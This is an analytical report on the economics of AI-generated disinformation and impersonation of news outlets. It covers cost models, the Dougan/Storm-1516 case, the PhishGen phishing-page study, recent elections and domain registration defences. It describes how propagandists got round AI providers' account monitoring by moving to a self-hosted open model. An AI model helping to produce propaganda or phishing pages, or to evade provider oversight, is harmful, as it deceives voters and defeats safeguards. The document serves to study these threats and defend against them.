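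In the year to July 2025, verifying one account cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the United Kingdom, $0.26 in the United States, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. Doppelganger's campaign of October 2026 used more than 1,000 amplifier accounts and over 50 seed accounts. Verifying 1,050 accounts at the American average would cost $273.

That is a minimum for such a campaign. Its operators also need software to run the accounts, network addresses that hide the accounts' common origin, and replacements for accounts that X suspends. A new account with a verified phone number still has no followers or posting history. The account that DFRLab found in 26 Storm-1516 campaigns had been posting for three years.

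The index also shows that the price of verification rose 12 percent for Telegram and 15 percent for WhatsApp in the month before national elections. Both services can show a user's phone number to others, so an operator who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. Demand from political campaigns may explain the rise, but a 15 percent increase would raise the price of a $0.26 verification only to $0.30.

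Adverts cost much more per reader. When Meta removed Doppelganger's accounts in September 2022, it put the network's spending on Facebook and Instagram adverts at about $105,000. The contractor's leaked screenshots show at least 74,000 clicks from May to July of that year. Dividing the spending by the clicks gives $1.42 a click. The true cost per click was probably lower, because the screenshots may not cover all the adverts Meta counted. Some clicks may have come from bots, which would raise the cost per human reader.

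Language models can write the posts and adverts and can probably make fake accounts look less alike, but they don't change what Meta charges to show an advert.

### The first cost model for written propaganda

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) was the first public attempt to calculate how much language models save propagandists on producing text. An earlier cost model covered faked video and audio. The paper looks at short social media posts, though Musser says its cost model can be extended to news articles.

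A post written by a person costs w/L, where w is the hourly wage and L is the number of posts the person writes in an hour. Musser took both from press reports on Russian "troll farms", offices where paid staff post under false names. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour, and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, so a post could cost between $0.06 and $1.91. Musser drew wages and outputs at random from these ranges and got an average cost of $0.44 per post.

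Generating a post of about 40 tokens (the word fragments by which AI companies charge) cost between $0.0006 and $0.0024 at 2023 commercial prices. Musser assumed a cost of up to $0.024 for an operator who runs a model on private hardware. If nobody checks the output, the model is always cheaper than a human writer.

Most campaigns would want somebody to check, so Musser also modelled a team in which the language model drafts and a person approves. The team is cheaper than a human writer if

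(w/(αL) + c)/p < w/L

Here α is how many times faster a person can review a post than write one, c is the cost of running the model for one post, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. Dividing by p accounts for the drafts the reviewer throws away. Since c is tiny compared with wages, the condition is roughly α > 1/p. If a person reviews posts five times as fast as they write them, using the model saves money when more than about one draft in five is usable.

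Musser didn't know α, so he varied it between 2 and 10. The table uses an α of 5, a cost of $0.44 for a human-written post, and a cost of $0.01 for running the model.

| Usable drafts | Cost of an approved post | Compared with a human writer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0.49 | 11% dearer |
| 25% | $0.39 | 11% cheaper |
| 50% | $0.20 | 55% cheaper |
| 75% | $0.13 | 70% cheaper |

This agrees with Musser's main findings that a model starts to save money when about a quarter of its drafts are usable and that a highly reliable one can save up to 70 percent. He estimated a saving of about $3 million over 10 million posts, with a 95 percent interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

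The interval is so wide partly because the wage data come from two very different workplaces. Cyber Front Z, a Russian operation that recruited in 2022, offered at most $2.78 an hour and expected 20 to 25 comments an hour, or 6 to 14 cents a comment. The Internet Research Agency advertised jobs in 2014 and 2015 at $2.86 to $9.53 an hour, and its Twitter staff wrote only five or six posts an hour, so each post cost 46 cents to $1.91. The average of $0.44 falls between these two ranges. With the settings in the table's last row, a saving of about 70 percent would be worth millions of dollars to an employer like the agency, but a comment farm paying ten cents a comment would save about $600,000 over 10 million comments.

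Paid commenters often paste the same text many times, and investigators use the repetition to find them. Besides saving money, a language model can write every post differently. Musser points out that his cost comparison leaves out this improvement in quality.

Musser states that the cost model covers only the writing. Some operations may spend more on maintaining a network of fake accounts and finding the right channels than on the text.

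### Why open models limit what monitoring can do

Companies such as OpenAI can watch how customers use their models and close the accounts of propagandists. Each closure sets the propagandist back, for example by making them open a new account. Musser found that a company can add very little to the cost of a campaign this way if the propagandist can download an open model instead.

If 75 percent of drafts from a monitored commercial model are usable and 50 percent of those from an open model are, the table puts the cost of an approved post at $0.13 with the commercial model and $0.20 with the open one. Monitoring can then add at most about seven cents a post before the propagandist would do better to switch to the open model. Both models cost far less per post than a human writer, at $0.44. The seven-cent limit shrinks as open models catch up with commercial ones.

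Switching has a fixed cost, F, for hardware and setup, which the propagandist recovers after F/(w/L − c) posts, assuming that nobody reviews them. At the average prices, the propagandist would recover the price of a $10,000 server after about 23,000 posts, or after about 500 articles that would otherwise cost $20 each.

Something like this happened to John Mark Dougan, the American behind DC Weekly and, later, many of the CopyCop sites. A Washington Post investigation, reprinted by the Sun Journal in October 2024, drew on more than 150 documents obtained by a European intelligence service. In spring 2024, Dougan's sites started having trouble reaching Western AI systems. He asked for money to build a server that could generate its own text, and a GRU officer made some of his payments after the trouble began. The server started running that summer. According to McKenzie Sadeghi of NewsGuard,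 his output and the number of sites then grew sharply.

So the restrictions meant that Dougan's backers had to pay for a server and probably faced some weeks of disruption. Musser also concluded that governments would gain little from training their own models for propaganda. This case fits that conclusion, since Recorded Future thinks the network runs an altered version of Meta's Llama 3.

The audience grew much less than the output. NewsGuard credited the network with 37.7 million views by May 2024 and 64 million by October. If both totals run from September 2023, as the second does, the network averaged about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million after. This rise of about 12 percent came during the last months of an American presidential campaign, when political stories attract more attention anyway.

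### Pages that a model writes from scratch

PhishGen, the October 2026 test by Ji and colleagues, gives the most detailed prices for AI-made web pages. The researchers had 14 language models write imitation login pages for Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the bank Wells Fargo. A page cost between $0.002 and $0.71 to generate with the commercial models.

The pages weren't very good copies. Sixty-one people compared a selection of them side by side with the real login pages and rated their similarity from 1 ("not similar at all") to 5 ("nearly identical"). The average rating was 2.02. This may understate how well the fakes deceive, because a victim normally has no genuine page to compare. The average also doesn't describe the typical page, because the researchers chose the selection to cover good and bad pages evenly.

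Of the AI-generated pages that displayed properly, 38.7 percent could also collect a password and store it. Most failures came at the last step, when the server should have saved the stolen data. Of 64 phishing kits from real attacks, 57.8 percent passed the same checks. The kits also reproduced logos more than twice as often as the AI-generated pages. Three of the stronger models did better than the kits at collecting passwords, with success rates of 71 to 90 percent.

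The low success rate doesn't apply to cloned newspapers, because a fake article doesn't need to store a password. The more relevant result for a news page is that 96.2 percent of the pages the models returned displayed in a browser. Cloned newspapers would probably still resemble the originals poorly, because the models did worse on more complex designs and often left out details such as the typeface and line spacing of forms. A newspaper's front page is more complex than a login form, and readers recognize it partly by its typeface.

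AI models that write web pages make little difference to someone cloning Le Monde, who can save the real page for free. They are more useful for invented outlets, where readers have no original to compare with the result, but even then they save only the price of a template.

Ji and colleagues deliberately left out hosting, domain registration and the effort of avoiding removal, so their prices cover a part of the fake that was already cheap.

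### One propaganda site before and after AI

Costs measured in the laboratory can't show what a propagandist does with the savings. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) had an unusual chance to study this in *Generative propaganda* because DC Weekly visibly changed its methods. They dated the site's adoption of an OpenAI model to September 2023 and compared its articles from before and after that date.

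DC Weekly published more articles and covered a wider range of subjects after it began using AI. In a survey experiment, researchers showed Americans articles from both periods and found that the AI-assisted ones were about as persuasive as the older ones. This matters for estimating cost because a cheaper article saves money only if it works about as well as the one it replaces.

The study can't prove that AI caused the growth, because it follows a single site where other things happened at the same time. In October 2023, DC Weekly had its first viral success, a false story that the wife of Ukraine's president had spent $1.1 million at a Cartier shop in New York. That success could also have led the site to publish more.

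The date when the site started using AI is also too uncertain for a clean comparison. According to documents the Washington Post reviewed, Dougan told his Moscow contact in mid-2023 that he was already filling the site with Russian news that AI had translated into English. If so, some of the "before" articles were AI-assisted too, and the comparison would understate what AI changed.

The Cartier story shows what work still required people. It relied on a video interview with a supposed former employee of the shop, who was actually a student and beauty salon manager from St. Petersburg. AI wrote much of the material around the story, but someone still had to find her, write her part and film her. A year later, a video smearing the vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz probably used an AI-generated speaker instead, according to NewsGuard. But Storm-1516 still used amateur actors in some of its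 videos in 2025.

### The Dougan files

On 10 November 2026, hackers published a large collection of data from Dougan's computers, including chats, emails, documents and photographs. It shows in unusual detail what an operator of invented outlets earns and who funds the work.

An anonymous source had shown the material to CORRECTIV in advance. Bernhard (2026) explains in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that the source described the collection as incomplete and that the newsroom checked samples against other data. One person confirmed having sent Dougan an email that appears in the collection. The files also contain a reconstruction of the program Dougan wrote to distribute AI-generated articles in bulk.

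The money came through the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation that Recorded Future had already named as Dougan's likely backer. *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (Hock, 2026) reports that a man calling himself Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake websites in 2022 and 2023. Press reports identify Khoroshevsky as an officer of GRU Unit 29155, which handles sabotage and political influence operations. The earlier documents showed payments from Khoroshevsky to Dougan's Moscow bank account from April 2022. Dougan told the Washington Post in 2024 that "no one sends me money for anything" and suggested that the documents were forgeries.

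Dougan himself seems to have received little of the money. In July 2022 he needed to show a balance of 165,000 rubles, just under $2,000 at the November 2026 exchange rate, to apply for a Russian residence permit. He didn't have it, and a friend sent him 70,000 rubles so that he could produce the bank statement. According to *Johnny on the spot* (Lyndell, 2026), he complained about meagre earnings and received "virtually no money" for his work.

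His bank balance and complaints may not show how much money he had. The balance dates from 2022, more than a year before his first viral story, and he complained in chats, some of them with people who had influence over his pay. Voxpot's *Peníze z Pekingu, správce z Moskvy*, a Czech report on the same files, mentions that visitors in May 2026 stayed at his six-bedroom house, which has a Russian bath and a home cinema. He also said he worked as an IT consultant, so he may have been badly paid for propaganda and still have had money from elsewhere.

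By then he had another customer. From February 2026 he ran the Czech site GNEWS.cz and four related sites. He moved them to new servers, built an app and set up automatic translation into eight languages. The leaked messages indicate that China pays for the site, which translates Chinese state media articles and gets thousands of dollars from the Chinese embassy in Prague for advertising banners. GNEWS.cz has a known Czech owner, so it isn't an invented outlet in the sense used here. But it shows how little labour a multilingual news site now needs, at least when one person can write the software.

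The files are consistent with what the price list suggests. One programmer on modest pay, with a server and a language model, could fill hundreds of sites. Storm-1516's other spending went on people and access to their audiences, including the officials who supervised Dougan, the performers in the videos and the influencers who spread the stories. Bernhard describes a team that still meets every few weeks in an office in central Moscow.

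### How much of the total is writing

A simple model shows when cheap writing matters. An operator publishes N articles at a cost of a each and pays d per reader for distribution to a total of R readers. The total cost is aN + dR.

This example assumes 1,000 articles, 500,000 readers, and that AI cuts the price of an article from $20 to $0.05. Both prices are reasonable. Twenty dollars would buy two to seven hours of work at the Internet Research Agency's wages. A 1,000-word article is about 1,300 tokens, which cost two to eight cents to generate at the 2023 prices Musser quotes.

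| Distribution cost per reader | Total before AI | Total with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | $20,000 | $50 | 99.75% |
| $0.01 | $25,000 | $5,050 | 80% |
| $0.10 | $70,000 | $50,050 | 28.5% |
| $1.00 | $520,000 | $500,050 | 4% |

The operator saves $19,950 in every row. That is almost the whole budget when distribution is free, but only a small share of it when the operator pays a dollar a reader. Doppelganger's Facebook adverts in 2022 cost up to $1.42 a click, which puts them near the bottom row. A false story that politicians repeat voluntarily belongs near the top, at least after the operator has paid to launch it.

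The same pattern holds for a fixed budget. At $0.10 a reader, the $70,000 that used to bring in 500,000 readers would now bring in 699,500, or 40 percent more. At $1 a reader, the old budget of $520,000 would bring in only 4 percent more readers.

The share of the cost that AI saves depends as much on the number of readers per article as on the price of reaching each one, and it is largest for articles with few readers. The example assumes 500 readers per article, but Doppelganger's links averaged only about 100 clicks per entry in the Bavarian records. At $0.10 a reader, finding 100 readers costs $10, so AI would cut the cost of an article with its audience from $30 to $10.05, or by about two thirds.

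CopyCop's operators spend almost nothing on finding readers for its filler, so they keep nearly the full saving, and they don't appear to pay for checking it either. Musser expected most campaigns to keep a human reviewer, except those in which the quality of each item doesn't matter.

The five cents per article excludes the wage of the person who runs the system. If this operator earns $2,000 a month, another assumed figure, and publishes 1,000 articles in that time, labour adds $2 to each one. The total with AI would then be $52,050 instead of $50,050 at $0.10 a reader, and $2,050 instead of $50 with free distribution. Apart from distribution, most of the cost of an article would be the operator's wage, and that cost per article would fall only if the same person published more.

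The old price of $20 may also be too high a starting point. A site that stole its articles paid almost nothing for them before AI, so AI would save it almost nothing. But it would gain text that is hard to trace to the original by searching for copied sentences.

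## Whether cheaper fakes mean more harm in elections

Generative AI has made articles, translations and voices cheap, while adverts and social media accounts cost about what they did before. The argument that cheaper fakes will do more harm in elections has five premises:

1. The cost of production used to limit the number of fakes.
2. More fakes reach more people.
3. Defence does not get cheaper at the same rate.
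4. An election is too short for removal to work.
5. Seeing a fake under a trusted name changes votes or trust.

Total exposure to fakes is the number of fakes multiplied by the average number of readers each one reaches. If the number of fakes rises tenfold but each reaches a tenth as many readers, total exposure stays the same.

### Was writing the bottleneck?

John Mark Dougan's output grew sharply once he had his own server to generate text, as the argument predicts. More recently, in October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to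 publish it. These were false personas rather than impersonated outlets, but they show one way that better text can lower the cost of distribution, since an article that a real outlet accepts reaches that outlet's readers.

Yet human writers at $20 an article would have charged about $2,000 for the same work, which any government can afford. The Russian campaigns weren't short of money. Doppelganger had spent about $105,000 on Facebook and Instagram adverts before ChatGPT came out.

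CopyCop's operators seem to have lacked original stories rather than text, since most of their American sites published only rewritten news. *State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) counts at least 65 Storm-1516 stories between July 2023 and December 2024, about four a month. The rate has since roughly doubled, but it's hard to say how much of the increase is due to AI rather than the election calendar or a larger staff.

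Cost matters more to people who make fakes for a living. NewsGuard found 73 TikTok accounts that used AI to spread thousands of fakes attacking the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, to earn money from the views. Such operators need each video to earn more than it costs. Cost also matters more to a small group that wants to imitate a regional paper in a language its members don't speak.

The premise is probably true of small operators and mostly false of the Russian state campaigns, but most of the evidence concerns the state campaigns. NewsGuard's count of 906 forged reports covers only three of those campaigns, so it cannot show whether small operators have started forging reports too.

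### Attention per fake

The best evidence that a fake can attract attention comes from Warren and colleagues. They studied 11 Storm-1516 stories that accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, or his wife of buying luxuries such as yachts and a vineyard. Because the stories contained words that hardly anyone had used about the couple before, such as "Bugatti" and "Cartier", the researchers could measure the share of all X posts about the couple that contained those words, from four weeks before each story appeared to four weeks after. They used a regression to compare each later week with the same story's average before publication.

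The share rose from less than 0.1 percent to 7.5 percent in the first week and fell to 1 percent in the second. Posts about the couple averaged 75,000 a day, so 7.5 percent of an average week's posts would be about 39,000.

Some of those posts were debunkings, which contain the same words. To exclude them, the researchers had a language model label a sample of 40,000 posts. The share that accused Zelensky of corruption, directly or by implication, rose from 10 to about 17 percent. In a check against human coders, 87 percent of the model's corruption labels were right, but it missed 42 percent of the posts that should have had one. If those error rates held throughout, the true shares were nearer 15 and 25 percent.

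Searches for the stories also rose from nothing to over 5 percent of Google searches about the couple. Influencers can be paid to post on X, but people have to be curious to search, so the searches are better evidence that real people noticed.

Because each story's effect fades within two weeks, the overall effect depends on how many stories there are. Eleven stories that each made up 7.5 percent of the conversation for one week and 1 percent for the next would together average 1.2 percent over the 18 months. Four times as many stories would average 4.8 percent if each drew as large a share as the first 11.

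There is good reason to doubt that cheaper fakes would do more harm in elections, because readers' attention doesn't grow with the supply of fakes. Matryoshka posts about a dozen videos a day. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of Matryoshka's clips about the US midterms could reach 200,000 views in its first hour, after which the counter stopped. The posts got almost no likes or reposts, and the operators had inflated the views with fake engagement. Inflated view counts may still be useful to a contractor who has to report results to a client.

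The same caution applies to NewsGuard's report that 30 false Storm-1516 claims about France and Germany reached "hundreds of millions of viewers", more than the two countries' combined population.

Chatbots could bring the fakes more readers, since Google has indexed Doppelganger's newest clones. But only 8 percent of American adults told the Pew Research Center they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election (Bode and Groome, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, 2026).

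Defenders of the premise can reply that only one fake has to spread widely. If each fake has an independent chance p of doing so, the probability that at least one of n fakes does is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 percent, that probability is about 10 percent for ten fakes, 63 percent for 100, and nearly 100 percent for 1,000.

If making ten times as many fakes cuts each one's chance of success to a tenth, 1,000 fakes do no better than 100. Two Russian campaigns, Storm-1516 and Matryoshka, suggest that something like this happens. Storm-1516 makes far fewer fakes than Matryoshka but appears to get much more genuine attention, probably because it pays influencers and puts more work into each story.

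### The cost of defence

American defences against foreign propaganda were weaker in 2026 than two years earlier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* reports that the Trump administration had scaled back efforts against foreign disinformation in elections. DiMolfetta's sources in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026) said that cooperation between the federal government, the states and technology companies was also weakening. O'Neill (2026), in *Foreign Threats to U.S. Elections Are Maturing Faster Than the Defenses*, doubts that the American system can adapt as quickly as foreign capabilities expand.

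These cuts show that the United States chose to do less, not that defence became more expensive relative to attack. A later administration could reverse them without any change in technology.

Defenders can use AI too. The classifier that Hounsel and colleagues tested in live use raised about 20 alarms for every real disinformation site. If a moderator needs two minutes per alarm, finding one site takes 40 minutes. If a language model filtered out nine in ten of the false alarms but kept the real site, the moderator would have about three pages to check, which would take six minutes.

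That would make detection about seven times cheaper, whereas a drop from $20 to five cents makes an article 400 times cheaper. But defenders don't have to respond to every article. Suspending one domain removes everything on it, and the loss of a single cloaking service broke most of Doppelganger's links on X in 2024. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) mention in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that X has taken down a network of 200,000 accounts. The cost of doing so hardly depends on how much those accounts had posted.

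AI helps defenders less with video. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had generated themselves.

The gap between the effort of making a fake and the effort of checking it is probably widest in languages with few speakers. An operator can translate a fake into Armenian for a few cents, but a person who reads Armenian and knows the local press still has to check a model's assessment of it. Larger countries have several organisations that do this work and often check one another's findings.

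### Two weeks before a vote

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterms, an X account with few followers posted two fake videos containing a baseless accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) gives an unusually detailed timeline of the attack.

Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared the post immediately. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos, and other accounts then pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists. One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts.

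The videos were removed in less than two days, compared with an average of 11.5 days for phishing domains, but they had already received hundreds of thousands of views. NPR doesn't mention a news logo on the videos, so the timing could differ for forged news reports, although these spread through the same kinds of accounts.

A fake published that early has time to fade, though. In Warren and colleagues' data, a story had lost most of its share of the conversation by its second week. Someone who wants voters to be talking about a fake on election day has to publish it in the last week or so. (Early voting lengthens that period, since some people vote weeks ahead.)

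Cloned sites can give defenders time to act before a campaign starts. Alethea found, for example, that Doppelganger's operators held their newest domains for 17 months. A forged video gives no such warning, because it isn't public until somebody posts it.

The case that cheaper fakes do more harm is strongest for videos that appear in the final days before an election, especially videos about voting itself. A false claim that a polling station has closed can do its damage in an afternoon. Researchers told NPR that they expected the Russian operations to turn to voting and ballot processing around election day.

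### Votes, trust and conversation

Researchers who looked for effects of foreign campaigns on voting behaviour and political attitudes have found no change in either, according to Warren and colleagues. Linvill, one of the three authors, told NPR, "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever." He thinks such campaigns can reinforce what people already believe.

If five million people vote in a state and the winner leads by one percentage point, or 50,000 votes, fakes would have to make 25,000 of the winner's voters switch sides to produce a tie. If 200,000 of the winner's voters had read a fake, one in eight of them would have to switch. Fakes that kept the winner's voters at home would have to affect 50,000 people, since each abstention changes the margin by one vote instead of two.

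Warren and colleagues argue that existing studies may underestimate propaganda's effect. These studies compare people who saw the propaganda directly with people who didn't, but the second group may have heard the same story from friends, politicians or the press. If indirect exposure shifts everyone's opinion by s, and direct exposure shifts the first group's by a further d, the comparison measures only d. If the whole effect came through retelling, the comparison would show no effect.

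They also argue that a campaign can succeed without changing beliefs. Earlier research on Twitter found that legislators tend to follow the topics the public discusses and respond most to their own supporters. A politician who sees posts about Zelensky's supposed yacht all over X might conclude that voters have turned against aid to Ukraine. In the interview that Jackson and Hendrix published, Linvill described this as changing what people talk about instead of what they think.

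This mechanism is plausible, but the study measured only the conversation and the searches, not whether any legislator changed position. It also provides little evidence about the effect of trusted names, because Storm-1516 spread the 11 stories through paid influencers, foreign media and made-up news sites, and relied little on the reputation of real newspapers. Isolating that effect would require comparing the same story with and without a real outlet's logo.

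Fakes could reduce trust even if they don't change votes. In survey data that Bode and Groome describe, election officials worried mainly about AI's accuracy on election matters and about AI-made content undermining confidence in elections. These are officials' expectations, and the survey didn't measure whether forged news reduced trust.

### Six elections

**The United States, November 2024.** Doppelganger copied The Washington Post and Fox News, and Dougan's network posed as local newspapers. AI wrote much of the text on Dougan's sites and probably generated the speaker in a video smearing Tim Walz. Storm-1516 also staged a video of someone tearing up ballots marked for Donald Trump, which US agencies publicly attributed to Russian operators within about a day. After the vote, the head of the federal election security agency said there was no evidence that malicious activity had materially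 affected election infrastructure. That assessment covered voting systems, not whether propaganda changed anyone's mind.

Before Germany's snap election in February 2025, NewsGuard found a network of AI-generated German-language websites, apparently Dougan's. VIGINUM also traced a fake Bild page to Storm-1516. In December 2025 the German government blamed Russia for Storm-1516 and accused it of trying to influence the election. Such an attribution does not show how well the attempt worked.

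Matryoshka spread 39 false claims about Moldova in three months, and NewsGuard was one of the organisations whose style it copied. NewsGuard attributed 17 million views on X, about seven per inhabitant of Moldova, to a separate Storm-1516 campaign. The governing pro-European party kept its majority in the September 2025 election. International observers described foreign interference that included illicit money, cyberattacks and disinformation, so the effect of forged news is almost impossible to isolate.

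**Hungary, April 2026.** NewsGuard identified 34 TikTok accounts that posted AI content attacking Péter Magyar, who was challenging Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. Meduza lists Hungary among the countries where Storm-1516 is accused of interfering in elections. An AI video can attack a candidate without using a newspaper's name, so counts of forged news reports could fall while the total number of fakes rises.

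**Armenia, June 2026.** A pro-Kremlin campaign produced 31 fake news reports in one week to help an opposition candidate who favoured closer ties with Russia. The wider effort against the government impersonated outlets including Le Point, whose name appeared on a video that may have needed only ordinary editing software. NewsGuard also found that one Turkish propagandist, Okay Deprem, had generated 40 percent of the claims in a major Russian operation against Armenia's leader. With one person producing so much, the operation doesn't seem to have needed AI to make up for a shortage of writers. NewsGuard's findings cover the supply of fakes before the vote, with little on how Armenians responded.

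In a campaign targeting the US midterms of November 2026, Matryoshka's operators put CNN's logo on 16 videos in which supposed celebrities urged Americans not to vote for Democrats, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). Graphika's *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections* describes other clips that imitated the BBC and Politico or falsely attributed statements to a journalist at the broadcaster MS NOW. Several of these clips claimed that Democrats were inventing Russian interference.

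The operators used AI for only some of this material. Meduza describes the celebrity videos as deepfakes, but Graphika found that some were genuine footage with false captions. Linvill told NPR that Storm-1516 typically films real actors and then uses AI to swap their faces, so it still has to find and direct people.

Two weeks before the vote, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats on intelligence committees, described a classified report on foreign meddling, which confirmed that Russia was using AI to spread disinformation. Himes said there was no sign of foreign interference in the mechanics of voting, though there was a "pretty robust influence environment".

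### How to read the midterms

On an optimistic reading, the fakes did little harm. Democrats, the main targets of the Russian fakes, did better than polls predicted and won both chambers of Congress. Talarico also won his race. *After the Vote*, a review by the social media monitoring company Open Measures, found many fraud rumours on election day but no offline disruption. The rumours grew out of real power cuts and machine faults, which people can misinterpret without seeing a forged news story. They subsided after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results.

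AI-made campaign adverts also seem to have had little effect. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting them, and 90 percent of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The spending was about 1,800 times what Doppelganger had spent on Facebook and Instagram by September 2022. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, concludes that the adverts failed. These were ordinary campaign adverts rather than imitations of news outlets, but if a budget of that size achieved so little, a few cloned newspapers would probably achieve less.

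Talarico's win alone can't rule out that the losing side's adverts had a small effect, since he might have won by more without the fake videos. A fairer test would check whether the nine Democrats whom Graphika lists as targets did worse relative to their polls than untargeted Democrats in equally close races.

Those who are alarmed accept that nobody has found changed votes, but argue that the results can't rule out a small effect, which would be hard to see in a clear victory but could decide a close race. Storm-1516 was still releasing new stories in late November, according to Linvill, and Doppelganger's French clones are already in place for the 2027 presidential election. The fraud rumours also ended quickly partly because of one man's statement, and Trump has since shared posts that cast doubt on the midterms, though so far they haven't caught on more widely.

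The evidence on voting favors the optimistic reading, while the evidence on attention favors the alarmed one. Neither reading helps much in determining how much of the effect is due to AI, because Storm-1516's most successful stories also relied on actors and paid influencers. The premise of each reading needs a more specific test.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
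| Production cost limited the number of fakes | small groups without state money start producing many | output follows elections and state budgets, whatever models cost |
| More fakes reach more people | the number of separate real viewers rises with the number of fakes | viewers per fake fall as fast as the number of fakes rises |
| Defence lags behind | staff time per confirmed fake stays flat while fakes get cheaper | staff time per confirmed fake falls as quickly |
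| Removal comes too late | most real views in the final week precede removal | defenders disable most clones and accounts before first use |
| A trusted name changes votes or trust | a real outlet's logo increases a false story's effect on voters | the story has the same effect without the logo |

Platforms hold the data needed for the test on viewers but rarely share it. Researchers could run the logo test themselves. They would show randomly chosen people the same false story with and without a newspaper's masthead, ask about their voting intentions and their trust in the paper a week later, and then tell them the story was false.

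## Ways to make impersonation harder

By the time anyone removes a fake, most of its readers have usually seen it. Some measures act earlier, when somebody buys a domain, pays for an advert or opens an account with an AI company. Others let people check where a story came from. The evidence on domain purchases again comes almost entirely from phishing.

### Prices and bulk purchases

ICANN paid for the most detailed study of why phishers prefer some registrars to others. Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues (2025), in *INFERMAL*, took 14,474 domains that phishers had registered themselves and that blocklists reported between August 2023 and January 2024. They then modelled how many such domains each combination of registrar and ending had, as

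e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a feature of the registrar or domain ending, such as the price in dollars, and the researchers estimated each b from the data. Raising x by one multiplies the number of phishing domains by e^b. The b for letting a customer's program open accounts or buy domains automatically was 1.60, which means about five times as many phishing domains.

| Feature | Phishing domains |
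|---|---|
| List price $1 lower | 6.6% more |
| Discount $1 larger | 49% more |
| Automated purchases or account creation | 401% more |
| Restrictions on who may register | 63% fewer |
| Email or phone check before purchase | 70% fewer |
| Free security certificates | 81% fewer |

The 49 percent figure applies to temporary discounts. A permanently lower price has a much weaker link with abuse. People often misquote the figure, partly because the study's abstract applies it to any one-dollar cut in fees.

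The last row is a reason to treat the others with caution. Free certificates should help phishers, so the few registrars that offered them probably differed from the rest in some other way. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) also stresses that the percentages are correlations.

The model also doesn't account for a registrar's size, so a discount that attracts all kinds of customers can look like one that particularly attracts criminals. When Nosyk and colleagues compared the phishing domains with about 15,400 harmless ones, each extra dollar of discount raised the odds that a domain was malicious by only 1.3 percent. Restrictions on who may register lowered the odds by 19 percent.

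Raising domain prices would add less to a propagandist's costs than to a phisher's, because propagandists need fewer domains. Phishers' domains cost an average of $4.71, against $8.62 for harmless ones, and half cost $2 or less. If the price of every domain rose from $2 to $20, a phisher who uses 10,000 a year would pay $180,000 more. Doppelganger's operators would pay $576 more to replace all 32 domains they lost in September 2024.

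Limits on bulk purchases have the same weakness. Interisle (2026), a consulting group, found that blocklists had flagged 10 percent of the domains with generic endings created in 2025, and estimates that buyers had registered 88 percent of the flagged domains in bulk. It defines bulk as at least ten flagged domains from one registrar, each registered within ten minutes of the last. CopyCop's 35 American sites might meet this definition because they were all registered on one day, but Doppelganger's three clones of May 2025 were too few.

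Buyers can also split an order across registrars. On one day in September 2024, a criminal group called FUNNULL spread a numbered series of .pink domains over three registrars. Registrars don't have much reason to look closely, since they make money from customers who buy thousands of domains. Interisle notes that tolerating abuse can be cheaper for a seller than deterring it.

### Identity checks and the NIS2 rules

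An identity check means the impersonator must also pay for a usable identity. Of the 31 registrars that Nosyk and colleagues tested, 26 sent a confirmation email to new customers, but only six checked that the phone number worked. Even a phone check adds little cost, because fraudsters can rent a number for a social media account for a few cents in some countries.

Checking buyers' identity documents is a higher barrier, though they can use stolen papers. ICANN contrasts Denmark's .dk with China's .cn. Both require identity checks, but little abuse is reported on .dk, while .cn is among the most abused domain endings. How carefully the checks are done evidently matters a lot.

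The EU's NIS2 Directive, in *Article 28, Database of domain name registration data*, requires registries and registrars to have verification procedures that keep registrants' details accurate and complete, and to publish the details that aren't personal data. They must answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours. A newspaper could use such a request to learn who registered a clone of its site. Even a false name could help link the operator's domains if the operator had used it for several of them.

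Germany's .de registry, DENIC, has published the names and contact details of organisations that own domains since December 2025, and it began screening orders for suspicious details in April 2026. Austria followed in October, according to Domain Brief's *Ab Oktober braucht jede .at-Domain eine Telefonnummer* (2026). Neither registry publishes the details of private individuals, so an impersonator can keep their details unpublished by registering as one.

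The verification deadlines are too long to stop a fake site that is used straight away. An Austrian domain with unverified details stays online for 21 days after the first request (Domain Brief, *NIS2 gilt jetzt auch für .at, nic.at meldet reibungslose Umstellung*, 2026), and a German one for about a month. Readers lose interest in a Doppelganger article within a day. Verification should work better against sites that operators hold in reserve, provided their details look odd enough for the registry to check them.

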